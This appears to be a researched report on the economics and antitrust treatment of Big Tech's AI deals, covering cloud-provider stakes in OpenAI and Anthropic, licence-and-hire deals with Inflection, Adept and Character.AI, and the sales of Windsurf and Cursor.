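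Microsoft has stronger rights to technology. It can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 under terms agreed in April 2026, though its licence is no longer exclusive, according to OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*. Microsoft has stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

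Amazon and Google resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, four times the 11% share of 2023. Anthropic therefore depends on its investors for access to customers as well as for chips.

### One investment, traced for a year

An invented example shows how the different kinds of income combine. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for 5% of a lab. The next year, the lab spends $8 billion on the investor's cloud, earns $12 billion from its own customers and pays the investor 20% of that revenue. At the end of the year, new investors value the lab at $300 billion, which makes the stake worth $15 billion. Suppose also that the cloud business has a 39% operating margin, as AWS reported in the third quarter of 2026.

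| | Effect on profit | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the stake | None | −$10.0bn |
| Cloud sales of $8bn, after costs | +$3.1bn | +$3.1bn |
| 20% share of the lab's $12bn revenue | +$2.4bn | +$2.4bn |
| Rise in the value of the stake | +$5.0bn | None |
| Total | +$10.5bn | −$4.5bn |

The company reports a profit of $10.5 billion in a year when the deal cost it $4.5 billion in cash. The example treats the cost of running the cloud as cash, although the company would have paid for much of the equipment earlier. Nearly half of the profit depends on what other investors think the lab is worth, and the company cannot spend that part until it sells shares.

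The cloud sales are sound only if the lab has customers of its own. Without them, the lab could still have spent $8 billion of the investor's money on computing, and the cloud company would have reported $8 billion of revenue even though no outsider had paid for anything. In this example the lab keeps $9.6 billion of its customers' money after the revenue share, so it could pay next year's cloud bill without a new investment if its other costs were small.

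The accounting also depends on the stake. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, while Amazon and Alphabet record changes in the value of their Anthropic holdings. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after a funding round.

Such valuations are approximate even for one contract on one date. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Amazon recorded a profit when the notes rose in value, and Anthropic recorded a loss because it counts them as debt.

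### Microsoft's $10 billion quarter

Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), which takes the figure from Microsoft's quarterly filing. That was about 11% of the company's revenue, and more than it received from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Microsoft's profit from OpenAI was smaller, because the $10 billion is revenue before costs.

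The total includes the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft as well as its Azure bill, according to dasTECHNO's German report *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft should receive 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the payments reach the cap. If OpenAI's revenue for the quarter had been $10 billion, for example, Microsoft would have received $2 billion as its share and $8 billion for computing. The revenue share is much more profitable than the computing, because Microsoft needs no extra chips to collect it.

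The stake itself added only $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. It had added $7.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, mostly because of a one-off accounting gain when OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft's percentage fell. These swings have little to do with how many people use ChatGPT, so Microsoft also publishes its results without them.

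Microsoft gets far more revenue from OpenAI than from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant it sells to office workers. Thirty million Copilot seats at full list price would bring in $10.8 billion a year, and OpenAI paid nearly that much in three months. At $40 billion a year, OpenAI's payments would also exceed the $35 billion that Microsoft needs to support its 2026 capital spending if servers last six years, but all of that money comes from one customer.

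Microsoft's dependence is also growing. OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, an average of $6 billion a quarter. By the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, up from $6 billion in June. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that OpenAI provides about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. That estimate depends on what Microsoft counts as AI revenue, so the 11% share of total revenue is the firmer measure.

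### How much of the spending is circular

Critics call these deals circular because the investor's money can return to it as revenue. The clearest case is Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement for Broadcom to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Broadcom is in effect lending Anthropic the rent, with 9% annual interest added to the debt.

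Amazon's investment has a looser link to Anthropic's purchases. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon agreed in April to provide up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each available once Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone. Amazon also held $6.2 billion of older interest-free notes when Anthropic filed its documents. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Google's further funding depends mainly on Anthropic's revenue.

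Most of the spending does not seem to be circular in this direct sense, because most of the money for it must come from others. Amazon's $18 billion is about 16% of the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, and Google's $33 billion is about 27% of the minimum promised to Google. In a single year, Microsoft received twice as much revenue from OpenAI as it had ever invested in the company.

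Anthropic increasingly pays for computing with its customers' money. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors were covering at least half of the bill. By the third quarter of 2026 those costs had fallen to 58% of revenue ($9.86 billion of $16.96 billion), as Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

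Circular financing can also involve several companies. Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All of them make chips or rent out computing, so they gain when Anthropic buys more of either. This is harder to measure than one supplier funding its own customer, because nobody can trace which investor's money paid for which chips.

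Fixed contracts add to the risk. Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google the difference if it spends less than the minimum, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the year from October 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a poor year. If demand for Claude fell for longer, Amazon would lose rent and resale fees, and the falling value of its Anthropic stake would add to its losses.

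### What the FTC staff found

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, a year after ordering the five companies to provide information. The staff found that the investors had significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights, along with varying consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud.

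The staff identified three ways the partnerships could harm competition. They might make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They could make it harder to switch clouds, because of contract terms and because software written for one company's chips needs work before it runs well on another's. And they could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that is unavailable to competitors. The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and they did not measure the possible harms.

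Later events support the concern about switching, although neither lab is tied to one cloud. Anthropic spent years building software that distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A smaller lab probably could not afford that. OpenAI gained more freedom to choose suppliers in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, but the same agreement committed OpenAI to buying the $250 billion of Azure services.

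Anthropic's own filing supports the concern about information. The company warns investors that cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms when they resell Claude, and that suppliers may learn about its operations and use that knowledge to compete with it. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning doesn't prove that Amazon or Google has misused any information. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began the study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

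### Customers that compete with their investors

Anthropic writes in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." These roles conflict more as the labs move into applications. ChatGPT competes with Google Search and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have taken programmers from GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's new document and spreadsheet tools compete with products from all three investors. While chips are scarce, those investors must also decide how much capacity to give a rival, and Anthropic warns that they may "prioritize their own compute needs".

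The labs are reducing their dependence in turn. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had agreements with AWS and Google Cloud when Microsoft allowed it to sell all its products on any cloud. Amazon has since invested in OpenAI, so it now owns part of both leading labs.

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, only 31% of the $895.4 billion it has promised for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over the contracts, those minimums come to about $34 billion a year. Its agreements with SpaceX, whose AI business competes directly with Anthropic, would cost about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is running, though either side can cancel them with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

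Anthropic also plans its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease what it needs. Rent will total $125.2 billion over five years. That is about $25 billion a year, more than Anthropic's yearly minimum with any of the three clouds. Anthropic expects these sites to take a growing share of its investment in computing. A cloud company that invested in Anthropic to secure a large customer may therefore be helping to fund its move to other data centres.

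On Microsoft's October 2026 results call, Nadella warned against relying on a few large tenants. According to Millward's report for CRN, he contrasted Microsoft's many business customers with "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", who can produce a few quarters of growth, and said "that's not a business, as far as I'm concerned". He added that Microsoft would still accept such business if the price was right. Millward took the remark as a criticism of other cloud companies, but it also applies to Microsoft, which had just reported that one customer provided 11% of its revenue.

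Amazon is less exposed to Anthropic than Microsoft is to OpenAI, at least on the contracted minimum. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment, spread evenly, is $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annual sales. OpenAI's $10 billion in one quarter equals 30% of Azure's quarterly revenue, although Microsoft may record part of the revenue share elsewhere. But Anthropic makes up about 19% of the future spending that customers have promised AWS, so Amazon's dependence could grow.

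### When a stake replaces an acquisition and when it blocks one

A stake is a good substitute for buying a lab if the investor mainly wants to rent out chips and offer popular models to its cloud customers, as Amazon does. Amazon already sells Claude through Bedrock, and Anthropic is worth more to it as a company that also sells through Google and Microsoft. If Amazon owned Anthropic outright, Google and Microsoft would have less reason to promote Claude or supply it with capacity.

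A stake also costs less than buying the whole company. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, 24 times the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta over the previous year. Even Alphabet or Microsoft would have to pay for it in shares. Stakes have also faced fewer legal obstacles. Britain's CMA decided in 2024 and 2025 that none of the three partnerships qualified for a merger investigation.

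A stake in an AI developer makes up for only part of the profit a cloud company loses when a customer switches to that developer's application. Suppose a business drops Gemini for Claude, and $100 of profit moves from Google to Anthropic. Google's 13.4% stake entitles it to $13.40 of that. Anthropic would have to gain almost $750 of profit for Google to break even through its shares alone, or somewhat less if Anthropic also rented more Google chips. If $100 of profit moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, Microsoft's 27% stake would entitle it to $27, plus its share of OpenAI's revenue. These shortfalls help explain why Google and Microsoft keep spending on their own assistants.

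Microsoft's experience also shows that a company can have rights to a technology without gaining its users. Microsoft was using OpenAI's models in its own products before ChatGPT existed, but OpenAI kept the ChatGPT brand and the direct relationship with ChatGPT's users.

A stake can also make a later acquisition harder. Amazon and Google could waive the limits on their holdings in Anthropic, but they would still have no votes, and the founders and the trust would have to agree to any sale. Each investor also has reason to oppose another's purchase of Anthropic, since it could lose a large cloud customer and a model it resells. Regulators may object even to a minority holding. The US Justice Department asked the court in the Google search case to make Google sell its AI investments, including Anthropic, but withdrew that request in March 2025.

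An investor's rights can also obstruct a lab's acquisitions. OpenAI's plan to buy the coding startup Windsurf failed in 2025, reportedly in part because Microsoft could have claimed access to Windsurf's technology. But an investor in a lab can still pursue smaller companies itself. Google already owned part of Anthropic when it hired Windsurf's leaders to work on a competitor to Claude Code.

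## Licence-and-hire deals: Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

A stake in a model lab gives a cloud company a share of the lab's profit but no authority over its engineers. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired engineers directly, through licence-and-hire deals with smaller AI companies. Lawyers call such a deal a reverse acquihire, whereas in an ordinary acquihire the buyer purchases a whole company mainly for its staff.

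### The parts of a deal

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, is the best documented of the three because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five arrangements, all from March 2024, but omits the sums involved.

Microsoft offered jobs to almost all of Inflection's staff. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to use Inflection's technology, which Inflection still owned and could license to others. It paid separately for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged its existing credit line to Inflection and agreed to lend some of the engineers it hired back to the company for a transitional period.

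Inflection reportedly received $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, according to *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

Investors have little choice but to accept such an offer. All three startups were in California, which does not enforce contract clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the founders could have left and paid the investors nothing. The licence protects the buyer, because the startup's owners might otherwise sue over technology that the engineers know. Microsoft told the CMA that this was why it wanted the licence.

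| | Microsoft and Inflection | Amazon and Adept | Google and Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Reported payment | $650m | About $330m | About $2.7bn |
| Startup's valuation in 2023 | $4bn | Over $1bn | $1bn |
| Payment as a share of valuation | 16% | Under 33% | 270% |
| Staff who moved | About 70, almost the whole team | About two-thirds | About a fifth |

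Only Google paid more than investors had recently thought the startup was worth. The other two payments look more like salvage.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022, and it released Pi in May 2023. Less than a year before the deal, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion and observers did not see it as a struggling company, according to a September 2026 article by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general. The CMA, which read internal documents from both sides, found a weaker business. Pi was about as accurate as many competing chatbots, but it attracted very few British visits, and Inflection could not keep its user numbers growing.

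Microsoft could have had Pi's users, but it told the CMA that it had no interest in them, in a second chatbot or in another trademark, because it had already invested in Copilot. The deal was therefore a way to build an application rather than buy one.

Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. In October 2024 the division relaunched the consumer version of Copilot with a voice mode and a friendlier manner, like Pi's. But fewer people who pay for AI named Copilot as their main tool in January 2026 than six months earlier. Microsoft's own MAI models have been the more useful result, and the company now uses them for some of the work in its office and coding assistants.

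Suleyman was still Microsoft's top AI executive in January 2026, according to Singh's Reuters story *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. In March Microsoft put another executive in charge of Copilot, and Suleyman turned to developing models.

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the hiring. It gave up on building a personal AI for everyone and began selling its models to businesses. In August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips, and let them export their data. By October it was selling companies an AI system that ran on Intel's chips.

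### Amazon and Adept

Adept was developing agents that operate ordinary software as a person does, by clicking and typing. Its founders and about 66% of its employees joined Amazon in June 2024, according to American Action Forum. Semafor later reported that Amazon had paid about $330 million for the licence. Adept had raised about $414 million, so the fee covered about 80% of what investors had put in. With the company's remaining cash, they roughly broke even.

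Adept said at the time that it made the deal because its original plan would have required spending much of its effort raising money to train models, leaving less for the agents it wanted to sell.

David Luan, Adept's chief executive, went on to run an Amazon research lab in San Francisco. In March 2025 the lab released a preview of Nova Act, a tool developers can use to build agents that work in a web browser. Nova Act fits Amazon's usual business of supplying developers, but it isn't an application that office workers or consumers would use directly. Luan left Amazon in February 2026, about 20 months after he arrived.

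A smaller Adept continued under its former head of engineering and said it would focus on agents built with its existing models. It has not had a widely used product since.

### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbots at Google and left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and hired both founders and roughly 20% of the staff, according to Gibbs Mura, a law firm that represents families suing Character.AI.

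Shazeer became one of the technical leads of Gemini. Google's models improved a great deal in the following year, and the Gemini app grew quickly afterwards, but his contribution cannot be separated from that of the hundreds of other people who worked on them. The $2.7 billion price was small for Google. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Alphabet spends that much on capital projects in about five days.

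Character.AI kept its app, its users and most of its staff, and began relying more on models from other developers. Most of Google's money went to Character.AI's shareholders, so the deal did little to fund the business.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits without admitting liability. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* describes a further suit, filed in August 2026, which again named Google, Shazeer and De Freitas. The licence-and-hire deal did not prevent Google from being sued, although such a deal should leave a startup's liabilities with the startup.

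In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer. Siegler writes in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (2026) that Anand took many of his technical staff with him. Disney and Character.AI signed a transition services agreement on 18 September, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and agreed the next day to sell some of its assets to Disney.

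Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that its costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to support itself (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Koebler found that it was still losing a lot of cash (*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

The auction took place in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up in November, won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology and for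 certain legal claims that belonged to Character.AI. Disney's agreement therefore looks much like a second licence-and-hire deal. Its price is less than 1% of what Google paid, and the two sales together come to about 2%.

The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the winning bidder and that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale. The attorneys general say the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer.

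Google's deal probably weakened Character.AI, which lost its founders and many of the people who built its models. But the deal is not the obvious cause of the bankruptcy. Four-fifths of the staff stayed, the company ran for two more years, and the most damaging lawsuits concerned a product that its founders had designed before they left.

### When a hire and a licence count as a purchase in the United States

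The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large purchases before closing. The reporting threshold was $119.5 million when the three deals took place, and all three payments were far above it. The threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026).

The companies did not file because the duty to do so covers only acquisitions of voting shares, assets, and interests in businesses that are not corporations, such as partnerships. It does not cover hiring employees. US officials have generally treated a licence as an asset only when it is exclusive, because an exclusive licence shuts out even the owner, much as a sale would. Under a non-exclusive licence, the startup can still use its technology and license it to others.

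If companies choose a structure to avoid the duty to report, however, the agencies can disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal, which can look a lot like a sale. AI models go out of date quickly, so a startup that has lost its engineers may be unable to do much with technology it still owns, leaving the buyer as the only company able to develop it. The argument that the deal amounts to a sale is strongest for Inflection, which lost almost everyone, and weakest for Character.AI, which kept most of its staff.

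No court has decided whether these deals must be reported. The law firm Goodwin says in its *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) that the answer depends on the terms of the licence and on any sign that the companies wanted to avoid review. The penalty for failing to file is about $53,000 a day, which is modest for companies of this size. If a court found that Google should have reported its $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, two years of fines would come to about $39 million, or 1.4% of the deal's value.

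A lawsuit to undo the deal would be a greater threat. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the companies had to report them. But the government would have to show that the buyer acquired assets and predict what the startup would have become without the deal.

NAAG argues that existing law allows for such predictions. In *General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court found that a coal producer's past output overstated its strength, because it had few uncommitted reserves left to sell. A startup's small sales may instead understate how strongly it could compete later. In 2023, a federal appeals court accepted that companies developing cancer tests were already competing, although only one had begun to sell a test. NAAG acknowledges that a startup might fail or change direction, and that moving its engineers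 to a larger company may speed up innovation.

### What US officials have done since January 2026

On 16 January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure companies were not using them to get around merger review. He also said no single rule could define when such a deal needs a filing, but the FTC might issue guidance in the coming months, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, worried that large companies might hire people to keep them from competitors, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

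On 4 February, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about the more recent deals. In the letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they called these deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They cited Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding startup Windsurf, Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq, and Meta's deal with Scale AI, which included a 49% stake. They noted that the agencies had already looked into all three deals from 2024. The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft and Inflection and an informal inquiry into Amazon and Adept, and the Justice Department was examining Google and Character.AI.

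Officials spoke more sharply about these deals in the spring. On 19 March an FTC official warned that failing to file for such a deal could break the law (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). A week later the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has called them a "red flag".

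No lawsuit had followed by July, when Goodwin suggested that the agencies may expect to lose without evidence of deliberate avoidance. Politics may be another reason, as the law firm Mintz points out in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* that the Trump administration generally favours lighter regulation of AI. In February, a Texas court struck down a longer HSR form that had taken effect a year earlier. The ruling made ordinary mergers easier to report, which removed one small reason for avoiding a filing, but it did not change which deals companies have to report.

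### Britain and the European Union

British law gave the CMA an easier starting point because it covers business activities, whatever legal form the deal takes. The CMA can review a transaction when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise can be only part of a business's activities. Buying equipment or recruiting staff on the open market does not count as acquiring an enterprise. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had got more from Inflection than it could have by acquiring the same things separately.

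Microsoft said that it had not acquired an enterprise, mainly because each employee had chosen to resign, the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting job offers, and Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology. The CMA disagreed because Microsoft had acquired a team with shared projects and ways of working that could start on Microsoft's products at once. The CMA thought that such a team could be an enterprise even without a licence.

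The CMA also needed the companies' combined share of chatbots to reach 25%, and it counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, the share would probably have been too small. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi put little competitive pressure on other chatbots and competitors could easily copy its features.

The European Commission also concluded that the Inflection deal was a merger, because it transferred Inflection's position in the market to Microsoft. But Inflection's sales were too small to meet the EU's thresholds, so the Commission relied on requests from seven member states to review the deal. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that countries cannot refer mergers that they have no power to review themselves. The seven withdrew their requests and the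 Commission dropped the case.

The Commission now encourages referrals from countries that have the power to review small deals. Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, and Nvidia has challenged the referral in court. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would generally protect purchases of startups from challenge, but not when the buyer is a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are. Goodwin adds that the draft would also let the Commission object to a merger that gives the buyer too much power over workers' pay, which matters for deals made mostly to hire people.

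### Evasion or rescue

American Action Forum defends these deals as an exit for investors and founders when an ordinary sale has become too risky. It cites research showing that US agencies challenged five acquisitions of startups between 2011 and 2019 but 14 between 2020 and 2023. Ferguson similarly blames the Biden administration's enforcement for the practice. But Google's Windsurf deal, Meta's Scale AI deal and Nvidia's Groq deal all came in 2025, under Trump, so fear of Biden's officials cannot explain them. Speed is probably a stronger motive, because a hiring deal moves engineers in weeks, while a contested merger can take more than a year.

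The argument that these deals were rescues fits Adept and Inflection reasonably well. Both companies' investors accepted far less than the last valuation, and the CMA concluded from Inflection's own documents that Inflection would have struggled to win customers. The people who describe these deals as rescues often gained from them, so the regulator's finding is stronger evidence than their accounts. The argument fits Character.AI badly, because Google paid 2.7 times the company's valuation to bring back a researcher who had left.

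The three cases show little sign of the hoarding that Meador fears, since the buyers put the people they hired to work on the buyers' own models. Officials would not necessarily have stopped the deals if companies had been required to report them. The CMA examined the Inflection deal in detail and cleared it. A US review would have mattered most for Character.AI, because it had about 20 million monthly users when Google hired its founders, and Google's own assistant was then far behind ChatGPT.

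## Windsurf and Cursor: who bought the AI coding startups

Windsurf and Cursor were among the startups that drew programmers away from GitHub Copilot. Both have since changed owners, though none of the four hyperscalers bought either one outright. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for Windsurf's leaders and a licence to its technology, and Cognition, another coding startup, bought the rest of the company. In August 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents out data centres, bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares.

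### OpenAI's offer for Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, made an AI code editor similar to Cursor. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy it for around $3 billion. The deal would have been OpenAI's largest acquisition, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, and OpenAI hoped it would help it compete in a market that GitHub Copilot and Claude Code then led.

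News that OpenAI might buy Windsurf hurt the startup before any sale took place. Windsurf's customers could use Anthropic's Claude models in the editor, and Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to them to keep its technology from reaching OpenAI. A coding startup that relies on other companies' models can lose part of its product because of who might buy it.

The talks then failed, reportedly because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required it to share its technology, and OpenAI could not get an exception for Windsurf. Microsoft, which owns Windsurf's direct competitor GitHub Copilot, could therefore have obtained Windsurf's code.

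ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* describes a wider quarrel between OpenAI and Microsoft at the time. They disagreed over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure, how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI's computing, and whether Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement on these far larger matters, which probably weakened its bargaining position over Windsurf. These accounts come from unnamed sources, so Microsoft's part in the failure is well reported but unconfirmed.

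### Friday to Monday

On 11 July 2025 Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff to join Google DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) put the price at $2.4 billion, and Google said it was taking no stake in the company. The money covered several years of pay for the new employees as well as a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf, so only part of it went to Windsurf's shareholders. Google had structured its deal with Character.AI the same way a year earlier.

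Over the weekend Windsurf was still independent, with its head of business, Jeff Wang, as interim chief executive. It planned to focus on large business customers. But within about two months it had lost its leaders, its buyer and some of its access to Claude.

On Monday 14 July, Cognition announced that it was buying Windsurf. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks. It wanted programmers to plan work in Windsurf's editor and hand pieces of it to several copies of Devin. Cognition did not disclose the price.

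| Company | What it ended up with | What it did not get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing | The product and users it had offered about $3bn for |
| Microsoft | A failed purchase by a competitor | Any rights to Windsurf's technology |
| Google | The chief executive, a co-founder, some researchers and a licence | Windsurf's users, customers and brand |
| Cognition | The editor, brand, customers, intellectual property and remaining staff | The people Google had hired |

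Four months later Google released Antigravity, a code editor designed around agents. Mohan helped introduce it, and Windsurf's team had been making the same kind of product, so the hires very likely shaped it. The amount of licensed code that went into Antigravity is not public. Google still had to find its own users for the editor.

OpenAI put its effort into its own coding agent, Codex, which had overtaken Cursor in JetBrains' survey by mid-2026. Losing Windsurf therefore seems to have done OpenAI little harm.

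### Cursor's position before the sale

Investors valued Anysphere at $2.5 billion in January 2025, $9 billion in May and $29.3 billion in November, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that credits TechCrunch for the figures. By April 2026 Anysphere was negotiating to raise another $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation.

Microsoft had also looked at buying Cursor but decided not to make a formal offer, and Cursor's leaders had turned down two approaches from OpenAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60 Billion*, which credits the business site Quartz. The report is second-hand and gives no reason for Microsoft's decision, but it is the best evidence that one of the four hyperscalers considered the purchase.

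Cursor still depended on models from its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI. Anysphere had its own model, Composer, but said its training work had been "bottlenecked by compute", according to Blockport's *SpaceX gets option to buy AI coding firm Cursor for $60B*.

SpaceX had plenty of chips but too few users. The company had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that xAI's traffic on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models, fell from nearly 6 trillion tokens a week in late 2025 to 0.6 trillion in April 2026.

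The two companies were already close. The American Bazaar reports that two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders left for xAI in February, and that Cursor planned to rent tens of thousands of xAI's chips to train its next model.

### From an option to a merger

On 21 April 2026 SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described this as part of SpaceX's effort to catch up in coding tools. The arrangement worked like a call option, a right to buy at a fixed price. SpaceX would owe $10 billion even if it did not buy Cursor, so completing the purchase would cost it only $50 billion more. Other investors were about to put money into Cursor at a $50 billion valuation.

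Granda (2026), in the PitchBook analyst note *SpaceX x Cursor*, expected SpaceX to buy Cursor if the startup could train a leading coding model on SpaceX's computers, and otherwise to pay the $10 billion and leave. SpaceX committed to the purchase within eight weeks, before the companies had released a joint model. Either the early results were good enough or the purchase depended less on them than Granda thought.

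SpaceX listed its shares on Friday 12 June at $135 each. The following Tuesday it signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, entirely in shares. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the share price was above $200 by then, which valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that a SpaceX subsidiary would merge into Cursor, and that Cursor's shareholders would receive $60 billion of SpaceX shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before closing.

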